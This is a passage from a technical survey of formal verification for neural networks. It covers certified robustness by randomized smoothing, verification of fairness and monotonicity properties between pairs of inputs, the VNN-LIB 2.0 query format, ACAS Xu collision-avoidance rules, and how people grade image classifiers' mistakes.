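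They use one denoising step where an image generator would use many. Each of the usual steps adds fresh noise, which destroys information about the original image, and the model replaces it with invented detail. The result looks sharper than the mostly faithful picture that one step gives, but it may show a different object. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) also found that extra steps reduced accuracy on clean ImageNet images. The added noise seems to be the cause, because Carlini and colleagues got better results on CIFAR-10 with a multi-step method that adds none.

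Their certified accuracy on ImageNet, in per cent, shows what the choice of σ involves:

| σ | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.8 | 71.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 77.1 | 67.8 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 60.0 | 50.0 | 42.0 | 35.5 | 29.5 | 13.1 |

The zeros come from the sampling limit. With 10,000 noisy copies, a unanimous vote certifies a radius of at most 3.2σ, which is 0.8 for σ = 0.25. More noise makes larger radii possible but obscures more of the image. Published comparisons usually quote the best result at each radius, so a method's results at radii 0.5 and 2.0 often come from different classifiers, and a user can deploy only one of them.

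The original theorem doesn't cover choosing the best σ for each image, because an altered image might get a different σ and so a different classifier. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) prove that σ may vary as long as it stays constant throughout the certified region. They choose σ with a second smoothed classifier, which has its own certified radius, and the final radius is the smaller of the two. If each certificate has a 0.05% chance of error, the total chance is at most 0.1%. They report ImageNet gains of 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% over earlier methods at radii 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, with about 60% more computation per prediction.

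### Certified accuracy on ImageNet

Invented detail also causes problems in training. If the denoiser turns a dog into a cat, the classifier is trained to call a cat a dog. In *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2024) therefore train mainly on denoised images that the classifier still assigns to the original class. In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) train one network, without a separate denoiser, to represent an image nearly the same way at neighbouring noise levels.

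| Certified accuracy (%) | Radius 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | Copies per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 49.0 | 37.0 | 29.0 | 19.0 | 100,000 |
| Carlini and colleagues | 71.1 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 29.5 | 10,000 |
| Jang and colleagues | 71.9 | 60.1 | 45.8 | 39.4 | 10,000 |
| Lei and colleagues | 64.0 | 51.2 | 40.0 | 32.6 | 100,000 |

Lei and colleagues describe their results as state of the art, but they compare them with their own re-run of Carlini's method. The re-run used a smaller classifier than the original and reached 61.0% at radius 0.5, compared with the original's 71.1%. Their clearer advantage is speed. A smaller version of their model still reaches 62.6% at radius 0.5, and it certifies an image in 6 seconds with 10,000 copies, while the re-run takes almost 4 minutes.

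Jang and colleagues report higher figures at every radius in the table, though their classifier used extra training data. Their lead over Carlini and colleagues at radius 0.5 is too small to mean much, since each group tested 1,000 images and sampling error alone is nearly three percentage points either way. The ten-point lead at radius 2.0 is well beyond that error. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) claim a new record on ImageNet in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*. They search for noise that makes the denoiser's output most confusing and train the classifier on the results.

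### Why the guarantee per pixel is so small

These radii are Euclidean, and they become much smaller when converted to the per-pixel limits used earlier. Changing all d values of an image by e gives a Euclidean distance of e√d. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, whose square root is about 388. The best possible radius for σ = 0.5 and 100,000 copies is 1.9, which guarantees only about 0.0049 per value, or 1.25/255. A limit of 8/255 would need a radius of 12.2 and a σ of at least 3.2, more than three times the full brightness range.

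Other kinds of noise would not help much. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) proves that any noise distribution that guarantees a fixed per-pixel limit for every base classifier must have a standard deviation that grows with √d for 99% of the pixels. As d increases, the noise eventually overwhelms the image. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) shows that no smoothing method that uses only the top class's probability can certify useful accuracy at per-pixel limits much above the order of 1/√d. Gaussian noise already achieves this rate, as *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) also concludes.

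Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images can tolerate more noise. If each pixel of a 56 × 56 image becomes a 4 × 4 block, averaging the block reduces the noise to a quarter, so σ can be four times as large. The Euclidean radius and √d then both grow by a factor of four, which leaves the per-pixel limit unchanged. With 100,000 copies, that limit is at most about 5/255 for both the small image at σ = 0.5 and the large one at σ = 2. Higher resolution therefore need not weaken the guarantee, but this argument gives no reason to expect a stronger one.

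According to the proofs, the only way to avoid these limits is to learn more about f than a single probability. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) describes double sampling, which also measures the vote under a second noise distribution and so requires more computation. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) analyses the limits theoretically.

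### Voting over brightness and rotation

Many changes that people ignore depend on only one or two numbers, and smoothing can add noise to those numbers instead of to the pixels. For example, a brightness shift adds the same number b to every pixel. The program classifies copies of a photograph with random shifts drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the photograph has already been shifted by c, the copies have shifts of b + c, which follow the same bell curve moved by c. The earlier proof applies in one dimension, so the result of the vote stays the same for every c smaller in absolute value than σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

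With σ = 0.3 and p = 0.95, the vote survives any shift below 0.49. On a 224 × 224 colour image, a shift of 0.49 has a Euclidean size of about 190, far larger than a pixel-noise certificate can cover. The argument holds only if shifts add up exactly, and they do not if a camera has already cut off values above 1. *General Lipschitz* (2023) reports certified accuracies of 67% to 69% for shifts of up to 0.4 in either direction.

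Rotating an image interpolates between neighbouring pixels, so turning it by 10 degrees and then by 5 gives a slightly different result from turning it once by 15. *TSS* (2020) identifies this interpolation error as the reason rotation is harder to certify than brightness or contrast. One solution is to divide the range of angles into short intervals, as a verifier would, and cover each interval with a pixel-noise certificate. *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) instead extends smoothing to the angle itself, and certifies rotations of up to 30 degrees either way for half the inputs from Restricted ImageNet, a simplified version of ImageNet.

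These methods need a formula for the change and for the result of applying two changes in a row. *GSmooth* (2022) notes that most complex changes have no such formula, and tries to extend smoothing to them.

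## Checking that similar cases get similar decisions

A proof of local robustness covers one input and its near copies, so it can't show that a bank treats two similar applicants alike. That requirement compares two decisions, and it needs a definition of "similar". Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, assume a distance d(x, y) between people, close to 0 for people who are alike in the respects relevant to the decision and close to 1 for people who are very different. They then require:

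difference between the outcomes for x and y ≤ d(x, y)

A Lipschitz condition limits how fast an output can change as the input changes. Here, the outputs for two people can differ by no more than the distance between those people. The classifier gives each person a probability of each outcome and then draws one outcome at random. The difference between two people's outputs is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. If the only outcomes are approval and refusal, this equals the gap between the two approval probabilities. An applicant at distance 0.1 from someone with a 70% chance of approval must therefore have a chance between 60% and 80%.

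The random draw is essential because without it, the difference between two outcomes is always 0 or 1, so any two people less than 1 apart would need the same decision. But it also means that two identical applicants who each have a 50% chance will get different results half the time.

A classifier that gives everyone the same probabilities meets the condition. Dwork and colleagues therefore look for the classifier that meets it with the smallest expected loss for the organisation making the decisions, by solving a linear program with constraints for every pair of people. They prefer this condition to statistical parity, which requires equal approval rates across groups, because a lender could achieve equal rates by deliberately approving unqualified members of a group.

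Their linear program builds a classifier for a known list of people, whereas a verifier must check an already trained network on every possible applicant.

### Three properties of pairs

Researchers who verify networks usually replace the distance with a rule for which pairs to compare. Three such properties are common:

- **Fairness:** for all x, x′ that differ only in a protected attribute: class(x) = class(x′)
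- **Monotonicity:** for all x, x′ with x′ᵢ ≥ xᵢ and all other features equal: score(x′) ≥ score(x)
- **Global robustness:** for all x, x′ with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε: class(x) = class(x′)

A protected attribute, such as gender or ethnicity, should not affect the decision. One form of fairness requires the decision to stay the same when only this attribute changes. Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, consider this too simple, because a developer can satisfy it by withholding the attribute from the network, even though other features, such as an address, may still reveal it. A stronger version also lets the other features differ by up to ε, so a man and a woman with nearly equal incomes must get the same decision.

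Monotonicity means that a stronger case never gets a worse result, as in the background section's rule about income and loans. Boetius and Leue's formula is far too strict because it lets the other features differ between the two cases being compared. Two applicants with equal incomes but different debts would have to get equal scores, so the score could depend only on income.

### Why strict global robustness is impossible

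A network can satisfy strict global robustness on a connected region only by giving the whole region one class. Suppose it approves applicant A and refuses applicant B, and every point on the line between them is a possible input. If we move from A to B in steps no longer than ε, the decision must change at some step, so two inputs within ε of each other get different decisions. If A and B are 1 apart and ε is 0.05, at least one of 20 steps violates the property. The same argument works along any unbroken path in the region.

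The stronger version of fairness has the same problem, because the walk can switch the protected attribute at each step. Basic fairness avoids it because it requires the other features to be exactly equal, so no walk is possible. Whole-number features, such as age in years, also prevent the walk if ε is below 1.

Boetius and Leue describe several ways to weaken the property. One limits how much the scores may change between nearby inputs, regardless of class. Another, a Lipschitz condition, limits the change in scores to K times the distance between the inputs. A third gives the network an extra output that means "not robust here" and exempts any pair in which either input gets it.

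### Running two copies of the network

Most verifiers accept only a condition on a single input. Self-composition turns a property of two inputs into that form. The verifier takes two copies of the network with the same weights, gives x to one and x′ to the other, and treats them as one larger network. It then constrains x and x′ jointly and searches for a pair whose decisions differ.

The function used earlier to explain exact verification can serve as a small loan model:

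m = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + 0.5

Now m is a score, and the bank approves applicants who score 1 or more. Let x₁, between −1 and 1, measure financial strength, and let x₂ be a protected attribute that is either 0 or 1. To check fairness, the verifier gives both copies the same x₁, sets x₂ to 0 in one and 1 in the other, and looks for different decisions. At x₁ = 0, the scores are:

- x₂ = 0: ReLU(0) − ReLU(0) + 0.5 = 0.5, so the bank refuses
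- x₂ = 1: ReLU(1) − ReLU(−1) + 0.5 = 1.5, so the bank approves

Changing the attribute x₂ alone can change the decision. When x₂ = 0, the two ReLUs cancel, so the score is 0.5 and nobody in that group gets a loan. When x₂ = 1, the score is x₁ + 1.5, and the bank approves everyone in that group with x₁ ≥ −0.5. The model is therefore unfair on three quarters of the range of x₁. Below −0.5 it refuses both groups, and a verifier that splits the range could prove fairness there.

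The same model is monotone in x₁, because a higher x₁ leaves the score unchanged in one group and raises it in the other. Separate bounds on the two copies are again too loose to prove this for the group with x₂ = 1. Each score lies between 0.5 and 2.5, so the bounds allow the stronger applicant to score 2 points lower. The verifier has to subtract the weaker applicant's score from the stronger applicant's before computing bounds. The difference is x₁′ − x₁, which is never negative. Doubling a network also squares the number of ReLU sign patterns that a complete verifier may have to check.

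Boetius and Leue show that adding two small, hand-built networks lets an existing verifier check many pair properties. The first network comes before the two copies of the model and generates only valid pairs. For monotonicity, it takes two values of feature i and passes the smaller to the first copy and the larger to the second, which ReLUs can do exactly because max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + b. The second network comes after the copies and returns a number that is at least 0 exactly when the pair satisfies the property. Boetius and Leue report no experiments, but they identify α,β-CROWN as a promising verifier because it accepts networks of arbitrary structure.

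### Exempting decisions with low confidence

Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, weaken the property by exempting decisions near a boundary, where a network should be unsure. Their condition is:

for all x, x′ that are close, with conf(x) > κ: class(x) = class(x′)

Here conf(x) is the highest probability the network assigns to any class, and κ is a threshold. Only one of the two decisions has to be confident. For robustness, "close" means every feature differs by no more than its tolerance. For fairness, the protected attribute must differ, and every other feature must differ by no more than its tolerance.

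Networks turn scores into probabilities with the softmax function. It raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total:

softmax(z)ᵢ = e^zᵢ / (e^z₁ + … + e^zₙ)

Marabou, the verifier they extended, works with piecewise linear functions and can't represent this exactly. Athavale and colleagues bound it using the gap g between the top score and its strongest rival, and the sigmoid function Sig(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)):

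Sig(g − log(n − 1)) ≤ top probability ≤ Sig(g)

The upper bound counts only the strongest rival, and the lower bound treats all n − 1 rivals as equally strong. For scores of 1, 0 and 0, the true probability is 0.576, the lower bound is 0.576 and the upper bound is 0.731. The paper prints a plus sign before the logarithm, which would give a lower bound of 0.845, but its proof implies a minus sign. The paper then replaces the sigmoid with 35 straight segments.

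The resulting error in the confidence is at most:

(n − 2) / (√(n − 1) + 1)² + 2δ

where δ is the error of the straight segments. Ignoring δ, the limit is 0 for two classes, 0.17 for three and 0.33 for five. To certify a three-class network at confidence κ, the program has to search for counterexamples from κ − 0.17 upwards. With ten classes the limit is 0.5, so the search would have to start at 0.5 or below, where their soundness theorem no longer applies. They describe the method as suitable for two to five classes.

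### Results on four small networks

Athavale and colleagues trained four networks with up to 50 neurons on public datasets about credit risk (German Credit), income (Adult), reoffending (COMPAS) and law students' bar exams (Law School). On German Credit, they found counterexamples to robustness at thresholds below 0.7 and proved robustness above 0.75. A binary search took 45 seconds to locate the threshold at which the network becomes robust. They proved the other three networks robust at every threshold above 0.5, in 50 seconds or less per query.

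Those last proofs are less impressive than they look. With two classes, the winning probability is never below 0.5, so a threshold of 0.5 exempts only exact ties and the walking argument applies again. Unless there is a wide band of ties, the Adult and Law School networks can pass only if they return a single class throughout each connected part of the input space, whatever the values of the continuous features. The Adult network was 77% accurate, but roughly three quarters of the people in that dataset earn $50,000 or less, so always predicting that class would be almost as accurate.

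The fairness results vary more:

| Network | Protected attribute | Threshold κ | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | Gender | 0.5 | Proved | 10 seconds |
| German Credit | Age | 0.5 | Proved | 11 seconds |
| COMPAS | Gender | 0.5 | Counterexample | 7 seconds |
| COMPAS | Ethnicity | 0.5 | Counterexample | 18 seconds |
| COMPAS | Ethnicity | 0.99 | Counterexample | 26 seconds |
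| COMPAS | Ethnicity | 0.999 | Proved | 171 minutes |

The COMPAS network has three classes, so the softmax error could overstate or understate the network's confidence on a counterexample. Athavale and colleagues ran the real network on one counterexample and found a confidence of 0.969, so the network is unfair with respect to ethnicity at thresholds below 0.969. It is fair above 0.999, and the range in between is undecided. For gender, they found counterexamples at every threshold they tried.

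### When the confidence is wrong

Verifying this property shows that similar cases get similar decisions, but the accuracy of those decisions has to be tested separately. A network can satisfy the property while confidently refusing every member of a large group of creditworthy people, provided that it also refuses similar applicants.

The result also depends on how confidence is calculated from the network's scores. In the loan model, suppose refusal has a constant score of 1 and approval has the score m. Confidence is then Sig of the gap between the two scores, and it peaks at Sig(1.5), or about 0.818, for the strongest applicants with x₂ = 1. No decision reaches a threshold of κ = 0.82, so the fairness property applies to none of them, and the model satisfies it even though it refuses everyone in one group.

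Rescaling the scores makes this worse. Dividing both scores by 100 leaves every decision the same, but the confidence never exceeds 0.504, so the model passes at κ = 0.51. Multiplying both scores by 10 also preserves the decisions, but it raises the confidence of the unfair ones enough that the model fails even at κ = 0.999. The threshold is meaningful only if the network is calibrated, so that its decisions at 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. Athavale and colleagues acknowledge that a network with low confidence can pass without offering real protection, and they leave calibration to a separate field of research.

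Such a proof at κ = 0.999 is worth little if almost no real decisions are that confident, so anyone who reports one should also report what share of real decisions have confidence above κ and how accurate those decisions are.

### What fairness verifiers have proved

Other verifiers check the basic fairness property without a confidence threshold. Fairify (Biswas and Rajan, 2023) divides the input space into parts, removes neurons that have no effect in a given part, and passes what remains to a constraint solver. *Correct-By-Construction* (Zhang and Sun, 2025) reports that Fairify's developers tried it on 25 classifiers for three tasks, found 19 unfair, and couldn't decide the other 6. For one Census network, Fairify took 178 minutes to process 21 of 16,000 parts. It found counterexamples in 15 of the 21 and couldn't decide the other 6.

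CertiFair, by Khedr and Shoukry (2022), also uses self-composition. Athavale and colleagues explain that CertiFair and Fairify both divide the inputs by their categorical features and compare only pairs in the same part. The decision can change between parts, but any change within a part counts as a violation. This suits fairness better than robustness, where a change in a continuous feature may legitimately change the decision. Athavale and colleagues add that Fairify handles only two-class networks, whereas their own method allows a few more classes.

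The remaining tools give more limited guarantees. *NNV3* (2026) certifies one person at a time. On the Adult Census data, it proved that changing only the protected attribute leaves the decision unchanged for 87% to 89% of samples, in under 0.8 seconds each. This share falls as the other features can vary more. The certificates cover the sampled people and, when the other features can vary, a region around each of them, but not the whole input space.

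*Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (2025) presents PyFair, which searches the branches of a doubled network for an unfair pair. Failing to find one proves that none exists only if the solver represents the network exactly and the search has covered every branch.

### Training a network to be fair

Because trained networks often fail these checks, researchers also try to produce fair ones. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) aims to repair existing networks so that they are provably fair. Zhang and Sun instead begin with an untrained network that is provably fair and try to keep it fair during training.

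They set the initial weights close to zero and check the result with Fairify, which proved all six starting networks fair in 2 to 38 minutes. The 38-minute run covered all 16,000 parts of the Census problem, which suggests that accurate networks are much harder to verify than untrained ones. The Census starting network was 75.4% accurate, about the same as giving every input the same answer.

The training method uses randomised response, a technique from survey research. The program keeps each person's true protected attribute with some probability and otherwise replaces it with another value. The replacement rate should make the attribute's average effect on each relevant weight zero.

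After training, the protected attribute of every person in the test set was changed. The table gives the percentage of people whose decision stayed the same, along with the percentage accuracy.

| Dataset (attribute) | Unchanged, ordinary training | Unchanged, Zhang and Sun | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, Zhang and Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census (gender) | 96.4 | 100 | 83.3 | 83.2 |
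| Bank (age) | 84.2 | 100 | 89.0 | 88.5 |
| COMPAS (race) | 90.1 | 100 | 72.5 | 67.8 |
| Law School (gender) | 25.6 | 100 | 84.4 | 84.4 |

Accuracy fell by about 0.7 percentage points on average across the nine combinations of dataset and attribute, but by nearly five points on COMPAS. Training on Census took 2% longer than usual. The main networks had five hidden layers, narrowing from 64 neurons to 4, and the largest network had about 8.4 million parameters.

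Zhang and Sun's argument doesn't support their claim that the trained networks are formally proved fair. In their central theorem, they conclude only that an updated network is "expected to be" fair, and they rely on averages and small updates. For example, a score might include the term w · s, where s is +1 for one group and −1 for the other. If training starts with w = 0 and assigns s at random, the average update to w is zero, but a real batch of examples will usually move w slightly up or down. Two applicants who differ only in s can then fall on opposite sides of the approval threshold.

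A perfect result on a test set can't rule this out. The method has good experimental support, but the paper gives a proof only for the starting networks and reports no formal verification of the trained ones. Removing the attribute from the input would satisfy the basic property exactly, with no need for verification. A proof is more valuable for the stronger version, which also limits the influence of features that stand in for the attribute.

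### Describing several networks in one query

Until 2026, VNN-LIB, the standard language for verification queries, assumed one network with one input and one output. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that properties that compare two cases needed special tooling. Engineers had to merge two copies of the network into a new file. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) object in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that the verifier then analyses a different file from the one in use and can't detect that the two halves are copies.

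Version 2.0 lets a query declare several networks. The fairness check on the loan model becomes:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(declare-network g
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input U real [2])
  (declare-output V real [1]))
(assert (>= X[0] -1.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 1.0))
(assert (== X[0] U[0]))
(assert (== X[1] 0.0))
(assert (== U[1] 1.0))
(assert (< Y[0] 1.0))
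(assert (>= V[0] 1.0))
```

Indices start at 0, so X[0] is x₁ and X[1] is x₂. The assertions describe a counterexample in which the bank refuses the applicant with x₂ = 0 and approves the otherwise identical applicant with x₂ = 1. A second query covers the reverse case.

The line "equal-to f" means that both names refer to the same network file, so the verifier can reuse bounds from one copy in the other. The declaration "isomorphic-to" covers networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a model before and after retraining. An engineer could use it to check that an update hasn't changed any decisions in a given region. A query can also refer to values inside a network. But the language has no exponential function, so a condition on confidence needs a network file that already includes softmax.

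Adoption of VNN-LIB 2.0 has been quick. Ladner and colleagues report that every benchmark in the regular track of the 2026 verification competition came with a version in the new format. The tools handled most of these and fell back on the old format when a file contained something they didn't support. The organisers want to use only the new format in 2027.

### Who decides which cases are similar

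A verifier can check any of these properties, but people have to define similarity. Dwork and colleagues call justifying the distance they use to measure it one of the most challenging parts of their framework. They want the distance to reflect the truth about who is alike for the task. Where nobody knows this, they would accept the best approximation society can agree on. The distance should be public and open to revision, and they expect a regulator to impose it or a civil rights organisation to propose it, because they don't trust the company making the decisions to choose its own.

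Dwork and colleagues point out that many institutions already use such measures of similarity. Lenders compare applicants by credit score, and some colleges combine grades with test results. But these measures may contain the unfairness that the property is supposed to exclude. If a group has had worse schools, its test scores may understate its members' ability. They discuss adjusting the distance so that the strongest members of a disadvantaged group count as similar to the strongest members of the rest of the population. A network could pass the check with the original distance and fail it with the adjusted one, so the choice of distance is partly a political decision.

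*The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) adds that people who are similar for one purpose may not be for another, so each task needs its own measure of similarity. It also notes that the condition applies only to similar people. Two very different applicants can get almost any pair of decisions, including ones most people would consider unjust.

Researchers have proposed learning the distance from human judgements. Dwork and colleagues suggest that machine learning could learn the distances between people in the same group, but that comparisons across groups need human insight. In one version, a program first learns distances within the general population. Experts then match each member of the protected group to the most similar member of the general population for the task, and these matches determine the remaining distances.

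Asking experts about every pair would take a lot of work, since 1,000 people form 499,500 pairs. Dwork and colleagues therefore ask how many answers are enough to keep every learned distance within a factor C of the true one, but they leave the question open. The guarantee can weaken by the same factor. If C = 2 and two people are truly 0.1 apart, the learned distance could be 0.2, and a classifier that satisfies the learned condition could give them approval chances of 50% and 70%.

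*Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021) mentions a related proposal by Ilvento, which relies on a human arbiter to judge similarity. Any such method must also handle experts who disagree with one another or with their own earlier answers. Until a learned measure has predicted human judgements on pairs it was not trained on, a short written rule is easier to defend, because the people it affects can read it and object to it.

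## Specifying and excluding obvious errors

A model can treat similar cases alike and still make a mistake that no competent person would make, such as telling an aircraft that its path is clear when another aircraft is straight ahead. A rule against such an error forbids one answer for every input in a region, and the hard part is usually describing that region.

### Rules for avoiding a collision

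Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on 45 small networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The networks take up less than 3 megabytes and replace an earlier design's lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes. Engineers had previously tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues consider this insufficient for the networks because a fault can lie between the tested points.

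Each network receives five numbers: the distance ρ and direction θ to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading ψ, and the speeds of both aircraft. The network scores five possible advisories: "clear of conflict", and a weak or strong turn to either side. The advisory with the lowest score is chosen. There is a separate network for each combination of the previous advisory (five options) and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation (nine values).

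One rule forbids the advisory "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and coming closer. In feet, radians and feet per second, it reads:

if 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960,

then score(clear) > lowest score among the four turns

Katz and colleagues proved this for all 42 networks they checked, in just under eight hours altogether. But the proof covers only a narrow region, where the aircraft approach each other at about 1,940 feet per second or more. They would meet in less than a second, too late for a turn to help much. The proof doesn't cover the same encounter at 10,000 feet, where good advice could still make a difference.

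Another rule concerns aircraft that will keep their vertical separation for a long time. If the previous advisory was a weak left turn, the network should either repeat it or report that the path is clear:

if 0 ≤ ρ ≤ 60,760, −π ≤ θ ≤ −0.75π, −0.1 ≤ ψ ≤ 0.1, and both speeds lie between 600 and 1,200,

then the lowest score belongs to "clear" or "weak left"

Here the intruder is behind and to the right, flying in nearly the same direction. After about 11 hours, Reluplex found an input where the network broke the rule and disagreed with the original table. Simulations had already shown the discrepancy, and the plan was to retrain the network.

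| Rule | Networks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: score for "clear" is at most 1,500 | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out |
| 2. Same situation: "clear" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proved, 35 refuted |
| 3. Intruder straight ahead and approaching: not "clear" | 42 | All proved |
| 4. Intruder straight ahead, moving away but slower: not "clear" | 42 | All proved |
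| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved |
| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear" | 1 | Proved |
| 7. Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 | Timed out |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear" or "weak left" | 1 | Refuted |
| 9. Intruder nearby after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | Proved |
| 10. Intruder far away after "strong left": "clear" | 1 | Proved |

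The 35 failures of rule 2 did not lead to any retraining. The networks strongly favour the previous advisory, so after a turn they may give "clear" the worst score even when the intruder is far away. Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour was acceptable, so the rule was wrong. A counterexample proves only that the network violates the rule, and a person has to decide which one to correct. Changing the rule could excuse a real fault, so engineers should record why they changed it and then check the networks against the new version.

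None of the ten rules states that the aircraft will avoid a collision. That would require a model of how both aircraft move after each advisory, which Katz and colleagues suggest combining with their method. ACAS Xu remains a standard test problem, and Ladner and colleagues list it among the benchmarks in the 2026 verification competition.

### Range rules for numerical estimates

Seshia and colleagues describe the general form of such "if-then" rules, with a pre-condition P on the input and a post-condition Q that the output must then satisfy:

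for all x: if P(x), then Q(x, f(x))

The output can also be a number, such as the remaining life of an aircraft component. Suppose a network estimates how many flight hours a bearing has left from its vibration v and its temperature T. An engineer may not know the exact answer for a worn bearing, but may be certain that one with strong vibration has at most 100 hours left:

if 8 ≤ v ≤ 12 and 60 ≤ T ≤ 120, then 0 ≤ f(v, T) ≤ 100

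Suppose that within this region the network computes 220 − 15v − 0.5T. Its highest estimate is 70 hours, at v = 8 and T = 60, which proves that it satisfies the upper limit. Its lowest estimate is −20 hours, at v = 12 and T = 120, which violates the lower limit because a life cannot be negative.

The engineer can write another rule for bearings with very little vibration and none for the cases in between. A wide output range is easy to justify but excludes only gross errors, and narrowing it to exclude more requires the engineer to know the right answer more precisely.

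### Why these rules stall on images

In ACAS Xu, "straight ahead" is a narrow range of one input. But no single pixel in a photograph measures the direction of an aircraft or the presence of a stop sign, so a rule about either has to describe how thousands of pixels vary together.

Separate limits on each pixel can't do this. The 5 × 5 image of a 1 used earlier has a white bar in the middle column, and moving the bar one column to the right gives another image of a 1. The smallest box that contains both images lets all ten pixels in those two columns take any value from 0 to 1. The box therefore also contains a completely black image, and a rule that everything in the box is a 1 would require the network to classify that black image as a 1.

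Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022) point out in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* that a formula covering every possible stop sign would itself be a stop-sign detector, so no trained network would be needed.

Seshia and colleagues suggest writing rules about a description of the scene instead, such as the positions of cars and pedestrians. A rendering program then turns each description into an image. This makes it possible to write "a pedestrian less than 10 metres ahead" as a simple range again. But, as with the generative models described earlier, a proof covers only images that the program can produce.

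### Forbidding only dangerous confusions

Engineers can avoid describing all stop signs by starting from one photograph and a perturbation set around it. Ordinary local robustness then forbids every change of class, including harmless ones. Seshia and colleagues use a more flexible form, with a set T(x) of forbidden answers for the photograph x:

for all x′ in the perturbation set: class(x′) is not in T(x)

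If T(x) contains every class except the correct one, the property is local robustness. For a stop sign, an engineer might include only the speed limits in T(x). The German traffic-sign collection that Xie and colleagues use has 43 classes, so if eight are speed limits, the verifier has to rule out eight wrong answers instead of 42. In the competition's format, as Ladner and colleagues describe it, a robustness query lists every incorrect class as a possible counterexample, so the engineer only has to shorten the list.

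Proving that "stop" always scores higher than every speed limit is enough to prove the rule, but the rule doesn't require this. Suppose an altered image scores 5 for "stop", 5.5 for a speed limit and 6 for "give way". The speed limit scores higher than "stop", but the network's answer is "give way", which the rule allows. A verifier that compares only "stop" with the speed limits would fail to prove the rule here, even though it is true.

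The shorter list also has to be complete. Reading a stop sign as "priority road" could be just as dangerous as reading it as a speed limit, so someone has to consider all 42 alternatives before deciding which to allow. The choice also depends on the correct class. A car that mistakes a speed limit for a stop sign brakes unnecessarily, which is usually less dangerous than the reverse. Seshia and colleagues argue that the effect on the whole system should determine which misclassifications matter.

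### How people judge the mistakes of image classifiers

*When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine et al., 2022) examines the mistakes of a strong image classifier with 3 billion parameters on about 20,000 ImageNet photographs. Earlier reviewers had approved more than one label for a photograph where appropriate. The classifier's answer was marked wrong 676 times. The five researchers reviewed these cases and found that in 298 of them the answer was correct or unclear, or the official label was at fault, which left 378 real mistakes.

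A mistake counted as major if a person who understands the class definitions would find it obviously wrong, such as calling dough a jigsaw puzzle. More subtle errors, such as confusing a kuvasz with a Great Pyrenees (both breeds of large white dog), counted as minor. About 155 of the 378 real mistakes (roughly 40%) were major, but these were only 23% of the apparent mistakes. A second, more accurate classifier made 249 real mistakes, 36% of them major, but the difference in severity was not statistically significant.

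On 1,000 images that people had also labelled, the two classifiers were 97.8% and 98.6% accurate, and the best person 97.4%. A model can therefore be more accurate than a careful person and still make mistakes that person would find absurd.

Those classifiers are now old, and newer studies have concentrated on correcting the labels. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel et al., 2026) relabelled all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, including the labels on the 3.8% of images that show none of the 1,000 classes. With the new labels, the measured accuracy of GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model that also reads images, rose from 72.5% to 77.6%. The accuracy of EVA-02, a classifier trained on ImageNet, rose only from 91.3% to 91.4%.

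The accuracies that Volkov and colleagues report for each group of images imply that about two thirds of EVA-02's remaining errors fall on the 9% of scored images whose original label was wrong. Some of these images are difficult, but EVA-02 may also have learned ImageNet's labelling errors.

The people who write the labels also make mistakes. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) asked trained annotators to recheck images where GPT-4o, an older model, disagreed with their new labels. The annotators saw the competing answers without knowing where each came from, and in about half of these cases they adopted GPT-4o's answer or added it to their own. A disagreement with the official label is therefore weak evidence of an obvious error until someone checks the image. Neither study grades the severity of the remaining mistakes, so they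 don't update the 40% figure from 2022.

### From graded mistakes to a rule

Vasudevan and colleagues found that the same confusion rarely recurs. Among 481 confused pairs of classes, most appeared only once or twice, and the most frequent appeared five times. A list of forbidden answers compiled from past mistakes would therefore miss most future errors.

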